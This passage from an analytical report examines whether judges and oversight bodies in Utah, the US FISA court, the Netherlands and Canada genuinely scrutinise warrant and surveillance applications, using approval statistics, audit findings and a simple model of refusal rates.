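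The typical adult reads about 238 words a minute. Judges know the format and probably read faster, but even at 650 words a minute they could not have finished a substantial share of the affidavits they approved. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of them. An affidavit's length had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on it (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). After controls for the judge, the district and the type of warrant, 600 extra words added about a minute.

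When Utah judges saw early results, they suggested innocent explanations for the short review times. Many warrants are for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers. These applications are nearly identical, and they are urgent because the body breaks down the alcohol. Affidavits also contain standard wording that a judge can skip, and a resubmitted application needs only a quick second look. The researchers excluded each of these in turn, and the results changed little.

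The researchers also read 231 approved applications chosen at random, expecting to find only a few mistakes, and found several with very thin grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and obtained a warrant for DNA samples from two people, although the affidavit never explained what the DNA would prove. The researchers then read 40 of the 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nearly 2,700-word application to enter a home at night without knocking. Another took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant did not say whose phone it was, so on its face it let police take any phone that fit the description. Anyone who read the page would have noticed the error, though it probably did no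 harm.

### How much the Utah figures prove

The researchers do not know how many applications judges should have refused. Utah keeps the text of approved applications but deletes the rest, so nobody can compare the two. A 98% approval rate could mean that officers rarely ask for a warrant without good grounds, or that judges miss the bad applications. The data also leave out sealed warrants and a few that officers still filed on paper. The measured times are upper limits on reading time, since a judge may open an application and then answer the phone.

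The Utah Judiciary rejects the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio, in *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That average doesn't contradict a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews pull up the mean, which was nine minutes in the study even after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. The judiciary could settle much of the argument by publishing a median from its own records.

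Individual judges may also describe their own habits accurately. Judge Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that he usually spends five to ten minutes on an application. He is on call for a week about every eight months, and requests can come while he is asleep. Judges on these shifts also handle arrest warrants, bail decisions and protective orders, so they have good reason to hurry.

The strongest evidence that something is wrong is how much judges differ. Within one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly everything while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If they saw similar applications, some of them must have been wrongly approving or refusing them. Officers told the researchers that they often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. If so, the lenient judges probably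 received weaker applications, and the true gap in strictness is wider than the gap in approval rates.

Experience also seems to matter. Former prosecutors' odds of approving a warrant were about 0.7 times those of other judges, and judges with law degrees were less likely to approve than the few without one. The researchers had expected former prosecutors to be more lenient. Perhaps having written or defended affidavits helps them recognise weak ones, though a correlation can't establish the cause.

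Judges reviewed warrant applications quickly even before officers could submit them electronically. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study whose observers watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the trouble of seeing a judge in person discouraged officers from applying without strong grounds. The number of applications is better evidence for this argument than the speed of review. Utah officers submitted about 27 applications a day in 2017 and 37 in 2019, and De Figueiredo and colleagues think that easier applications explain part of the rise, along with the growth of digital evidence.

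Later review seldom corrects a bad approval. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but American courts generally admit it if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. People whom the police search but never charge have no trial at which to challenge the search. The harm may also be irreversible. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead. The judge had signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes, including the one for her home. Later investigations found that the application contained false statements. A judge who took longer might have asked why the police needed to enter without warning, but could not have known which statements were false.

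Utah may not be typical, because it has only about half as many trial judges per person as the country as a whole, so its judges are probably busier. Still, a reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, thinks the same shortcomings are likely in other states, and no other state has the data to show otherwise.

### Wiretaps

American judges almost never refuse a wiretap. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps that ended that year, 873 approved by federal judges and 862 by state judges. The total was 24% lower than in 2024, mostly because the Drug Enforcement Administration had finished clearing a backlog of cases.

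The summary for 2025 doesn't include the number of refusals, but an older table from the same office, *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*, lists both requests and approvals. Between 2005 and 2015, officials requested 30,694 wiretaps and judges authorised 30,686 of them. Judges therefore refused eight requests in eleven years, or about one in 3,800, a lower rate than the UK commissioners' 0.18%.

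Much of the screening happens before the judge sees the file. A senior Justice Department official must approve an application for a federal wiretap on phone calls, and the application has to explain why ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. Wiretaps also cost an average of $92,963 each in 2025, so agencies have little reason to ask for one on a hunch.

The law also provides for some review after approval. A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days, and officials who want longer must go back to a judge, who can ask what the tap has produced. Judges granted 1,242 extensions in 2025. One federal wiretap in a California drugs case was extended ten times and ran for 330 days. After a tap ends, the court normally notifies the people named in the order, so at least some targets can challenge it.

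### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve spying inside the United States on foreign powers and their agents. The Chief Justice selects its eleven members from among federal judges. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone line or account to be monitored. Unlike an ordinary search warrant, the court's order does not require a finding that the search will produce evidence of a crime.

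The procedure is even more one-sided than an ordinary warrant application, because most targets never learn they were targeted. In 2025 the government targeted between 500 and 999 people under electronic surveillance orders, and it gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it intended to use information from foreign intelligence surveillance. The court can appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae, and normally must do so when a case raises a new or significant question of law. It made seven appointments in 2024. Advisers mostly help with questions of law, so they rarely test the facts about a particular target.

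Government lawyers must send the court a draft at least seven days before they want a decision. The court's staff lawyers review it and raise questions, and the government may add facts, narrow the request or drop it. The government files a final application only after this exchange, which is why two official counts for the same year look so different.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified eight of them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts drafts that the government abandoned after learning the court would refuse them, and changes the court required at the draft stage. Its figures for electronic surveillance and physical searches are below.

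| Court's decision | 2024 | 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 | 61.1% |
| Modified | 64 | 82 | 31.9% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 | 5.8% |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Total decided | 307 | 257 | 100% |

The 2025 approval rate is therefore 100% for final applications, about 99% if abandoned drafts count as refusals, and 93% if partial denials count too. The court approved only 61% of proposed orders without a substantive change, down from 74% in 2024. The court may have become stricter or the government may have sent it harder cases, but the figures don't show which.

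A modification changes the proposed order, but not always by much. The court might shorten the surveillance, remove or redefine a target, tighten the rules on handling private information, or require an extra report. The count of modifications also misses some of the court's scrutiny, because it excludes cases where the court's questions led the government to add facts to the application without changing the proposed order.

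The judges also have more time than their counterparts in Utah or the UK. Eleven judges shared 257 of these applications in 2025, or about 23 each, on top of their ordinary court work. But all their questions concern a document the government wrote, so if an agent leaves out an awkward fact, the judge has no reason to ask about it.

### What the Inspector General found

The FBI left out awkward facts when it applied to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. It obtained four successive surveillance orders between October 2016 and June 2017, each approved by a different judge. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, published a review of all four applications. The Inspector General is an internal watchdog with wide powers to demand documents.

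Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten in the renewals. The FBI did not tell the court that Page had earlier given another US agency information about contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It overstated the record of Christopher Steele, a former British spy whose reports were central to the application. One of Steele's main sources later gave the FBI an account that cast doubt on those reports, but the renewals left this out. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had misled the court on purpose, but was not satisfied with their explanations.

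Each renewal gave a new judge the chance to catch the problem, but each judge relied on the same people for the facts. Horowitz's team reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. No court could do that for every application, and reading the application more carefully would not have revealed the altered email.

The FBI's Woods Procedures are meant to prevent inaccurate applications by requiring agents to keep a file of evidence for every factual statement they make to the court. To see whether Page's case was unusual, Horowitz reviewed a sample of 29 applications about Americans and other US residents from eight FBI field offices. He reported in March 2020 that the FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in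 the worst.

Horowitz's full audit in September 2021 found more than 400 breaches of the Woods Procedures in the same 29 applications. The FBI had also checked its wider records and found that the supporting file was missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications the court approved between January 2015 and March 2020.

In December 2019, before the audit, the court's presiding judge ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications reliable. The FBI's director announced more than 40 changes, including new forms for agents to report information that might weaken their case. The court later barred officials from preparing surveillance applications while they were under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on earlier ones. The Justice Department conceded, more than two years after the surveillance ended, that the last two orders against Page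 had lacked probable cause.

Congress changed the law in 2024. As ODNI describes the changes, every application must now include a certification that it is accurate and complete, and must disclose any information the applicant knows of that might clear the target, unless it merely repeats what is already there. Officials who use press reports or material from political sources must disclose where it came from. The same judge must generally handle all renewals against an American, and so can compare each new application with the earlier ones. Employees who deliberately mislead the court face mandatory discipline. Judges still depend on the applicant for the facts, but leaving them out is now riskier.

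### Does it matter if most errors were small?

Defenders of the system say that Horowitz's totals make the problem sound worse than it was. After his first results, the FBI and the Justice Department reviewed all 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court. They judged only four, less than 2%, to be material, meaning that they could have influenced the finding of probable cause. Many of the rest were slips such as a wrong date.

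That is a fair reply to the raw totals, but the department was judging the importance of its own mistakes. If the four material errors fell in four separate applications, they affected about one application in seven, which is a lot for a form of surveillance that people can seldom challenge. Horowitz did not choose the sample at random, though, so that rate can't be extended to all 7,000 applications.

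The sample also tested for only some of the faults in Page's case. Horowitz's staff checked whether the file supported what the FBI had written, but they did not search the rest of the FBI's records for facts that it should have included. The most damaging faults in Page's case were omissions, which can mislead a judge even when the file supports every statement in the application. The 209 errors may therefore exaggerate the harm from careless drafting while giving little indication of the more serious danger from omissions.

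The other defence is that approval works mainly by making applicants prepare more carefully, because they know a judge will read the file. Some evidence supports this. The government abandoned three surveillance applications in 2025 after learning the court would refuse them. Utah officers withdrew about 4% of their first submissions, and de Figueiredo and colleagues accept that police have good reasons to write applications that will succeed.

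But this effect depends on how much scrutiny applicants expect. FBI agents knew that a judge would read the application but would not normally see the evidence behind it. When government lawyers audited the supporting files, they told field offices in advance which applications they would examine, so agents could tidy those files and neglect the others. The Utah officers who waited for a friendlier judge were also responding to expected scrutiny, but they changed the judge instead of the application.

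## What do the Dutch and Canadian approval bodies show?

A single board decides all requests from Dutch intelligence officers, so they cannot wait for a more lenient judge. In 2025 the board refused 206 of 4,615 requests, or 4.5%, about 25 times the UK commissioners' refusal rate in 2024. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner decides only about a dozen cases a year, but publishes the reasons for every decision and can approve part of an authorisation while refusing the rest. The Dutch services complained that prior approval did not suit fast-changing cyber operations, and since July 2024 a temporary law has moved part of the check to a later stage.

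### The Dutch board

The Netherlands overhauled its intelligence law in 2017 and created the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), roughly the "review committee for the use of powers". The board began work on May 1, 2018, when the law came fully into force (TIB, 2018). It checks requests from the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD) to tap phones, hack computers, search homes or bug private rooms. Two of the board's three members have a judicial background and the third is a technical expert.

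As under the UK's double lock, a minister decides first. The TIB then applies five tests to the minister's permission. The power must be necessary, its harm must be proportionate to its purpose, no less intrusive method may be available, the operation must be as targeted as possible, and the request must meet the law's formal requirements. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service may not go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, so the TIB reviews an operation that runs for years many times. It handles nearly 100 requests a week and decides about 96% of them within a week of the minister's permission.

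A separate body, the CTIVD, reviews what the services do during and after an operation. In the UK, one office handles both approval and review.

| Period | Requests decided | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to March 2019 | 2,159 | Not given | AIVD 4.5%, MIVD 5.8% |
| April 2019 to March 2020 | 2,355 | Not given | AIVD 1.7%, MIVD 3.1% |
| 2022 | 2,902 | 67 | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 3,383 | 148 | 4.4% |
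| 2024 | 4,445 | 159 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 4,615 | 206 | 4.5% |

More than half of the refusals in 2024 and 2025 were at least partly for lack of proportionality. In 2025 poor targeting was the second most common ground and lack of necessity the third. Some faults were careless omissions, such as not mentioning that another person used the same device or what an earlier operation had produced. The TIB classed just over a quarter of the AIVD's refusals in 2025, and about 15% of the MIVD's, as avoidable. It blamed this partly on the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. In its first year, the TIB had attributed a fall in the AIVD's refusal rate partly to better reasoning and fewer avoidable mistakes. The refusal rate therefore depends on how carefully the services prepare their requests as well as on how strict the board is.

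The TIB eventually approved nearly 70% of the requests it refused in 2025, after the services amended them, for example to use the power against fewer people. The other 60 were either dropped by the services or refused more than once. They made up 1.3% of all requests, about one a week. Some concerned "non-targets", people or companies who pose no threat themselves but may have information about someone who does. The services want to use their powers on non-targets much more often than the TIB thinks the law allows.

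The TIB has also caught the services giving it false information. Between April 2019 and March 2020 the AIVD misinformed it several times, and the TIB found out only because it asked questions. The TIB reported that both services misinformed it the following year, and that in a few cases even their first answers to its questions were wrong. Questioning applicants before deciding clearly helps, although nobody knows how many false statements the TIB failed to question.

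In an emergency the minister can give permission orally and the service can begin at once. The TIB then decides while the operation is running, and if it finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected. A case counts as urgent if the service has to act within seven days of learning that it needs the power. The TIB (2025) describes a request that the AIVD withdrew after the board questioned it and later resubmitted under the urgent procedure. The new reasons did not fit what the board already knew, and the board had the results destroyed. In July 2024 the TIB and the CTIVD also complained that in more than half of urgent cases the AIVD took over ten days to put the minister's oral permission in writing. Urgent requests fell from 5.7% of the total in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025, possibly because of the complaint.

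### Disputes over what needs approval

In autumn 2024 the AIVD asked to search traffic it had intercepted from internet cables, and mentioned that it was using a neural network, a type of machine-learning program, to analyse the data. The AIVD thought its general power of automated data analysis covered this. The TIB refused the request, ruling that analysing cable data in this way needed a specific permission, which the AIVD should have submitted to the board. The CTIVD agreed. By December 2025 the services had still not used a new legal power for automated analysis of such data, because the disagreement was unresolved. A single refusal can evidently affect much more than the one request counted in the statistics.

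The other long dispute is about organised crime. The AIVD investigates criminal networks that might endanger national security, for instance by corrupting officials. The TIB holds that the AIVD must explain why each target's aims or activities threaten national security, and that evidence of a crime is not enough. Without this requirement, the service could use its secret powers for police work. In December 2024 the TIB and the CTIVD wrote jointly to the interior minister about this risk.

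The services could not appeal the board's decisions. The committee that evaluated the 2017 law called this a design flaw, because the board's reading of the law could stop an investigation and nobody could overrule it. The same criticism applies to any ex ante veto whose holder also decides its scope.

### Why the services wanted a later check

Before the temporary law, the services told politicians that the 2017 law was holding them back, especially against state-backed hackers from countries such as Russia and China. Since the board usually decides within a week, delay cannot be the whole problem. The larger difficulty is that a request must describe in advance things that officers may discover only after they start.

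*Factsheet voorgenomen wijzigingen in de Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 2017*, a briefing for parliament on changes to the law, argues that cable interception starts out untargeted by definition, because the services cannot yet know which streams of data matter, and becomes more targeted as they filter the data and discard most of it. The briefing therefore recommends testing both beforehand and in real time how targeted an operation is.

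The temporary law covers investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands. It lets officers add a target's new identifiers to a running operation without a new request, which helps if a hacker moves to a different server. The CTIVD checks these additions, the exploratory stage of hacking, and the technical risks that arise during an operation. It can order a service to stop or to destroy data. The TIB still approves cable interception beforehand, but in the exploratory phase the services no longer have to show that it is targeted.

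The law still requires some checks in advance. After rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the services now need the TIB's approval to collect data in real time about whom someone contacts and where they are. The law also lets ministers appeal either body's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

Parts of this arrangement went unused for 15 months because the CTIVD was not ready to supervise them. The government had promised it ten extra staff in 2022 but did not find it enough office space until April 2025. The CTIVD (2025) told parliament that it achieved full binding supervision only on October 1, 2025, except over the disputed automated analysis. The TIB had refused to assess requests under the new law unless the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations. Without that condition, the services could have used the looser rules before anyone could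 enforce the later check.

### What the temporary law has achieved so far

In 2025 the TIB received 70 requests under the temporary law, 1.5% of its total, and refused three, all from the MIVD. In one, the MIVD had left out known technical risks of a hacking operation, which the board happened to know about from its other work. In another, it had not explained why the temporary law applied at all.

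The defence minister appealed against the remaining refusal. In May 2025 the Council of State found that the TIB had misunderstood how much the minister had permitted and how the service would reduce the data it collected, so it annulled the refusal and told the TIB to decide again. This is a rare documented case of an authoriser refusing on mistaken facts, and the mistake would probably never have become public without an appeal.

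But the right of appeal has slowed the board down. When it refused a request, it used to explain briefly to the services what was wrong. Now it must address every legal point in case the Council of State reviews the refusal. The Dutch interior and defence ministers (2025) complained that a few decisions had taken more than four weeks, and suggested a statutory deadline.

In one case the TIB expected to refuse to renew an operation that had run for years, and feared that an appeal would interrupt the operation. It suggested that the service apply under the older law instead, and approved that request immediately. This was sensible, but it meant that the law designed for speed was the slower route. The TIB had also advised an applicant on how to get approval, which is uncomfortable for an independent authoriser.

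Officials disagree about whether the change has improved intelligence. The ministers reported, based on interviews with the services' own staff, that the law had given the services a better view of hostile states, but conceded that it was too early to say whether it had met its aims. The TIB (2025), which sees what each operation produced when a service asks to renew it, had not noticed the significant extra results that the services had promised from hacking. It was also disappointed by cable interception, where the services were collecting and analysing more data but still finding little of relevance.

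The CTIVD has not yet used its power to stop an operation or have data destroyed. It regards that power as a last resort and says milder interventions have worked because the services know the power exists. That may be right, but the CTIVD had held its full powers for only two months when it said so. A reviewer reluctant to interrupt operations would probably also leave the power unused, and the CTIVD says it weighs the impact of a binding decision before making one.

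Dutch ministers have already proposed applying a rule made for one kind of threat to all investigations. After a referendum on the 2017 law, the government promised that the intelligence services would filter out traffic from popular streaming and download services, such as Netflix and Spotify, as soon as they intercepted it. The temporary law dropped that promise for investigations of state hackers. The intelligence services then found it impractical to run two collection systems, so in December 2025 the ministers proposed dropping the early filter for all investigations and destroying irrelevant data later. They agreed not to make the change until parliament had debated it.

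The temporary law expires on July 1, 2028, and the government expects a permanent replacement that summer. The CTIVD expects the new law to go further in replacing prior approval with binding supervision during operations. The CTIVD and the TIB want to merge into a single supervisor with binding powers, and the TIB reports that the government seems to have agreed. A merged body could use what it learned from supervising ongoing operations when it considered new requests. But it would also review operations it had approved, and the CTIVD acknowledges that it will need an internal structure that avoids any appearance of bias.

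### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada created its Commissioner's post in 2019. The Commissioner must be a retired superior court judge and works part-time. The current Commissioner, Simon Noël, reviews authorisations for the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles electronic spying and cybersecurity, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The responsible minister, or in some cases the director of CSIS, first authorises the activity and gives reasons. Noël then decides whether those reasons are reasonable, which in Canadian law means justified, transparent and intelligible. The agency cannot begin the activity until he approves it.

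Each authorisation covers a broad category of activity, such as the types of crime that undercover CSIS staff and their informants may commit, so there are few to decide. The reviews took only 4.5 full-time staff and about C$1.6 million in 2024–25, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report*. The figures below come from the Office's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026).

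| Year | Reviewed | Fully approved | Approved in part or with conditions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 48 | 9 | 1 |

Commissioners rejected only one of the 58 authorisations outright, but they narrowed nine others or attached conditions to them. In a partial approval, the commissioner finds that the minister's reasons support only some of the activities, and the agency may carry out only those. Without this option, a commissioner who objected to one activity would have to reject them all or approve them all.

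In 2025, for example, Noël approved eight of the nine classes of otherwise illegal acts that the public safety minister had authorised for CSIS. Commissioners had approved those eight in earlier years, and Noël refused the ninth, which was new. The law forbids CSIS to justify certain acts, including causing bodily harm, detaining someone or violating a person's sexual integrity. The minister had repeated these limits without explaining how they applied to the offences in the new class, so CSIS staff could not have been sure what they were allowed to do. He also had not considered how the acts might affect institutions such as universities, the press and democratic bodies.

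The file also contained a suggestion that CSIS might be allowed to infringe a constitutional right if a court could later find the infringement justified. CSIS had never interpreted the law that way. Noël said he expected it to keep its existing interpretation unless it presented a detailed case for changing it. The agency can learn what to fix from a published decision like this, and outsiders can judge whether the decision was sound, which they cannot do with the UK's refusals.

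Noël can also shorten an approval. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a dataset about foreigners for five years, but had not supplied information about an earlier incident in which it kept Canadians' data for too long. Noël let CSIS keep the dataset for one year. CSIS answered his concerns, and he approved the renewal in 2025.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner also attaches remarks to his decisions, which raise concerns without blocking anything. He made 33 in 2025. CSE used to tell its minister that it "may" pick up information about Canadians by accident, and after his remarks it now says that it "will". Agencies have good reason to respond because they will need his approval again.

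In Canada, as in the Netherlands, the limits of an authorisation cause repeated disagreements. CSE may carry out other activities that are reasonably necessary to support the ones its minister authorises. In 2025 some of its documents suggested that it could use one authorisation to support work under others. Noël held that the law did not permit this, but he approved the authorisation because its wording was narrower than that of the documents.

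Renewals let Noël compare CSIS's earlier promises with the results. CSIS had made few searches of one foreign dataset in five years, which weakened its claim that keeping the data was likely to help. Noël approved the renewal, but noted that CSIS needed the staff and resources to use the data as well as a theoretical use for it.

Wesley Wark, who writes about Canadian intelligence, approves of this light approach. In *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, he says the office is "not in the business of gumming up stuff" and only makes sure that decision-makers have got it right. *Intelligence Commissioner’s 2024 annual report* (2025), a post on Lux Ex Umbra, a specialist blog about CSE, welcomes the release of the redacted decisions and credits Noël and his predecessor with slowly revealing more of what the agency does.

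Noël still has no legal right to see Cabinet confidences, even when the minister relied on them, and he has argued that he cannot fully judge a minister's reasons without them. His approval also does not guarantee that staff will follow the rules. Between 2020 and 2023, CSE shared some information with foreign partners without first removing details about Canadians. An internal review found that the cause was a failure to follow CSE's own policies. Noël was satisfied with the agency's response, but recommended that it adopt a policy on when to tell the public about such incidents.

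## Does a high approval rate mean that approval is a rubber stamp?

Between 1979 and 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received 33,900 requests and refused eleven. Critics in the press, the law reviews and Congress took this 99.97% approval rate as evidence that the court was a rubber stamp. They could say the same of the UK's judicial commissioners, who approved 99.8% of applications in 2024, or of Utah's judges, who eventually approved 98%. The usual reply is that applicants who expect scrutiny drop or repair their weak cases before filing, which leaves little to refuse. This may explain the high rates, but an authoriser who never read the applications would also approve nearly all of them.

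### Why applicants might file only strong cases

Clarke argues in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that approval rates can be high because the government avoids filing weak requests. Applying takes time, and lawyers who argue a hopeless case embarrass themselves in front of judges they will meet again. The government has also applied so often that it knows what the judges want, so it has little reason to file a request it expects to lose.

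Clarke adds that the court comments on drafts, which lets government lawyers repair or abandon doubtful requests before filing them. Without those comments, the lawyers would probably file many requests with an 80% or 90% chance of success, and the court would refuse some of them.

Clarke finds high approval rates in other proceedings where the judge or official first hears from only one side.

| Request | Period | Approved |
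|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence surveillance | 1979–2012 | 99.97% of 33,900 |
| Federal and state wiretaps | 1968–2012 | 99.93% of 50,419 |
| Search warrants with delayed notice to the target | Year to September 2008 | 99.6% of 763 |
| Re-examination of a patent | 1981–2013 | 92% of 12,874 |
| Restraining orders for domestic abuse, Connecticut | 2009–2013 | 90% |

Clarke concedes that judges might be rubber-stamping wiretaps too, so the comparison cannot show that the court isn't a rubber stamp. Still, the lower approval rates fit the theory. People who seek protection from a violent partner have rarely applied before and can't know exactly what a judge requires. Utah's police officers also had little practice. They filed about ten applications each over nearly three years, and judges refused about 6% of their first submissions.

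The theory is weaker when applying takes little effort, as it does with electronic warrants. An officer who can also resubmit after a refusal loses little by trying a weak case.

Reggie Walton, then the FISA court's presiding judge, defended its approval rate in a 2013 letter to senators, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Judge Offers Glimpse Behind Veil Of Secret Surveillance Court*. He wrote that the annual figures count only final applications, after the government has altered or withheld others. Walton later reported that over three months the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, suspected that neither the critics nor the officials were entirely right, because government lawyers would show drafts to the court's staff and correct them. Critics can still object that about 76% went through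 without substantive changes, but Lin notes that this is well below 99%.

Walton's defence is hard to reconcile with Clarke's. If a quarter of the requests needed substantive changes, the government was not removing all the defects on its own. The changes are better evidence of scrutiny than the government's caution, because they show that the court found defects. But the count is rough. Lawfare quotes Walton describing it as an attempt to measure "informal communications" between the court and the government.

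### The same refusal rate from opposite systems

Suppose that a share b of all draft applications is defective. Applicants drop a share k of the defective drafts before filing, and the authoriser catches a share c of the defective applications that remain. If the authoriser never refuses a sound application, the refusal rate is

c·b(1−k) / (1−bk)

The top line is the share of drafts that the authoriser refuses, and the bottom line is the share that applicants file. The table shows what happens to 10,000 drafts, 10% of them defective, in two imaginary systems.

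| | Careful applicants, strict authoriser (k = 98%, c = 90%) | Careless applicants, lax authoriser (k = 0, c = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dropped before filing | 980 | 0 |
| Applications filed | 9,020 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 18 | 20 |
| Refusal rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Defective applications approved | 2 | 980 |
| Defective share of approvals | 0.02% | 9.8% |

The two refusal rates are identical, but the lax authoriser lets through nearly 500 times as many defective applications. The UK commissioners' refusal rate of 0.18% is compatible with either system. These results change little if applicants repair their defective drafts instead of dropping them.

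A stricter authoriser may refuse fewer applications, because applicants drop more of their defective drafts before applying. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective. If applicants drop half of those and the authoriser catches half of the rest, the refusal rate is 2.6%. If the authoriser catches 90% and applicants respond by dropping 98%, the rate falls to 0.2%. The Dutch refusal rate also depended partly on how carefully the services prepared their requests.

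But deterrence depends on the authoriser catching defective applications. If an applicant gains as much from a wrongful approval as it loses from a refusal, filing a defective application is worthwhile whenever the chance of refusal is below 50%. If the authoriser catches only 2% of such applications, filing one is worthwhile unless the loss from a refusal is at least 49 times the gain from an approval. Applicants might still be careful because they have good lawyers or strong professional standards, but the authoriser would not be the cause. A claim that the authoriser deters bad applications therefore needs separate evidence that it would catch them.

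The formula also covers only defects that someone could find. Suppose another 2% of drafts leave out an important fact, and neither the applicant's lawyers nor the authoriser discovers it. The careful system would then approve about 100 times as many defective applications as before, but its refusal rate would barely change. The FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page had faults of this kind.

### Evidence that would separate them

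Six kinds of evidence would help, but none of the warrant systems has all of them.

| Evidence | Utah search warrants | US foreign intelligence court | UK judicial commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Yes, to the second | No | No, only average workload |
| Questions asked and changes made | Refusals and resubmissions | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Differences between reviewers | Yes | No | No |
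| Blind second review | No | No | No |
| Planted defective applications | No | No | No |
| Unlawfulness found later | Rarely | Yes, through audits | Yes, through inspections and a tribunal |

Time per case limits how much an authoriser can catch. A Utah judge who approved a long application in 46 seconds could not have checked it, so the Utah review times are strong evidence of weak scrutiny in at least some cases. Long reviews are much weaker evidence of effective scrutiny, because a judge can read every word and still miss a false statement.

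Questions and changes show that an authoriser is reading the applications. The US court changed or refused about two-fifths of proposed surveillance applications in 2025, so it is probably not a rubber stamp. The UK commissioners' refusals and requests for information together made up only about 1.5% of applications, although IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* says that they regularly ask for more information before deciding. Such counts include only the faults that an authoriser noticed, and some changes are trivial. Canada's published decisions are more useful, because a reader can see what the Commissioner objected to.

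**Differences between reviewers** suggest that some decisions are wrong, but don't show which ones. Part of the gap between strict and lenient judges in Utah may come from the vagueness of probable cause. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1982 survey that asked 166 judges how certain they had to be to find probable cause, and the answers ranged from 10% to 90%, so two judges could read an application with equal care and reach different decisions. The Dutch board decides as a single panel, so nobody can make this comparison there.

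In a **blind second review**, another authoriser re-decides a random sample of applications without knowing the original decision. Among 100 approvals, the strict authoriser in the example would almost certainly have let through no defective applications, and the lax one about ten. The second reviewer would need more time or more evidence than the first, since otherwise both might miss the same faults.

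The nearest equivalent to a blind review is the Utah researchers' reading of 231 approved warrants, though they knew that judges had approved them all. They found several with very thin grounds. They should have expected none with the strict authoriser and about 23 with the lax one. Their finding suggests that perhaps a few per cent of approvals were doubtful, if their judgment was right. De Figueiredo and colleagues propose random audits in which a second judge reviews all of a colleague's decisions over an hour. These audits would give Utah a blind review if the second judge decided before seeing the first decision.

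Planted applications measure the catch rate directly because the tester knows which ones are defective. Ten would be enough to tell the two imaginary authorisers apart, since the strict one would catch about nine and the lax one probably none.

Investigators have used a fake proposal to test the ethics boards that must approve many medical experiments on people before they begin. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. It sent the plan for a trial to three real boards. One approved it unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes called the device "probably very safe". A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

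The board that approved the trial had accepted a false claim that the US drug regulator had already cleared the device. A search of the regulator's public database would have found no such clearance. The other two boards asked for the supposed animal test results and a diagram of the incisions, and GAO's investigators gave up because they lacked the expertise to answer. Three boards are too few to show how often boards in general catch bad proposals, and GAO had deliberately picked boards that required little initial paperwork. Even so, this small test is better evidence about those boards than a 99% approval rate would be.

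Nobody appears to have run a similar test on judges who approve warrants. Officers swear that their affidavits are true, so a tester who submitted a fake one would need legal protection and a way to stop police from carrying out the warrant if a judge approved it. An independent inspectorate could arrange both if the judges agreed to unannounced tests. Without such tests, estimates of how many defective warrant applications judges catch are guesses.

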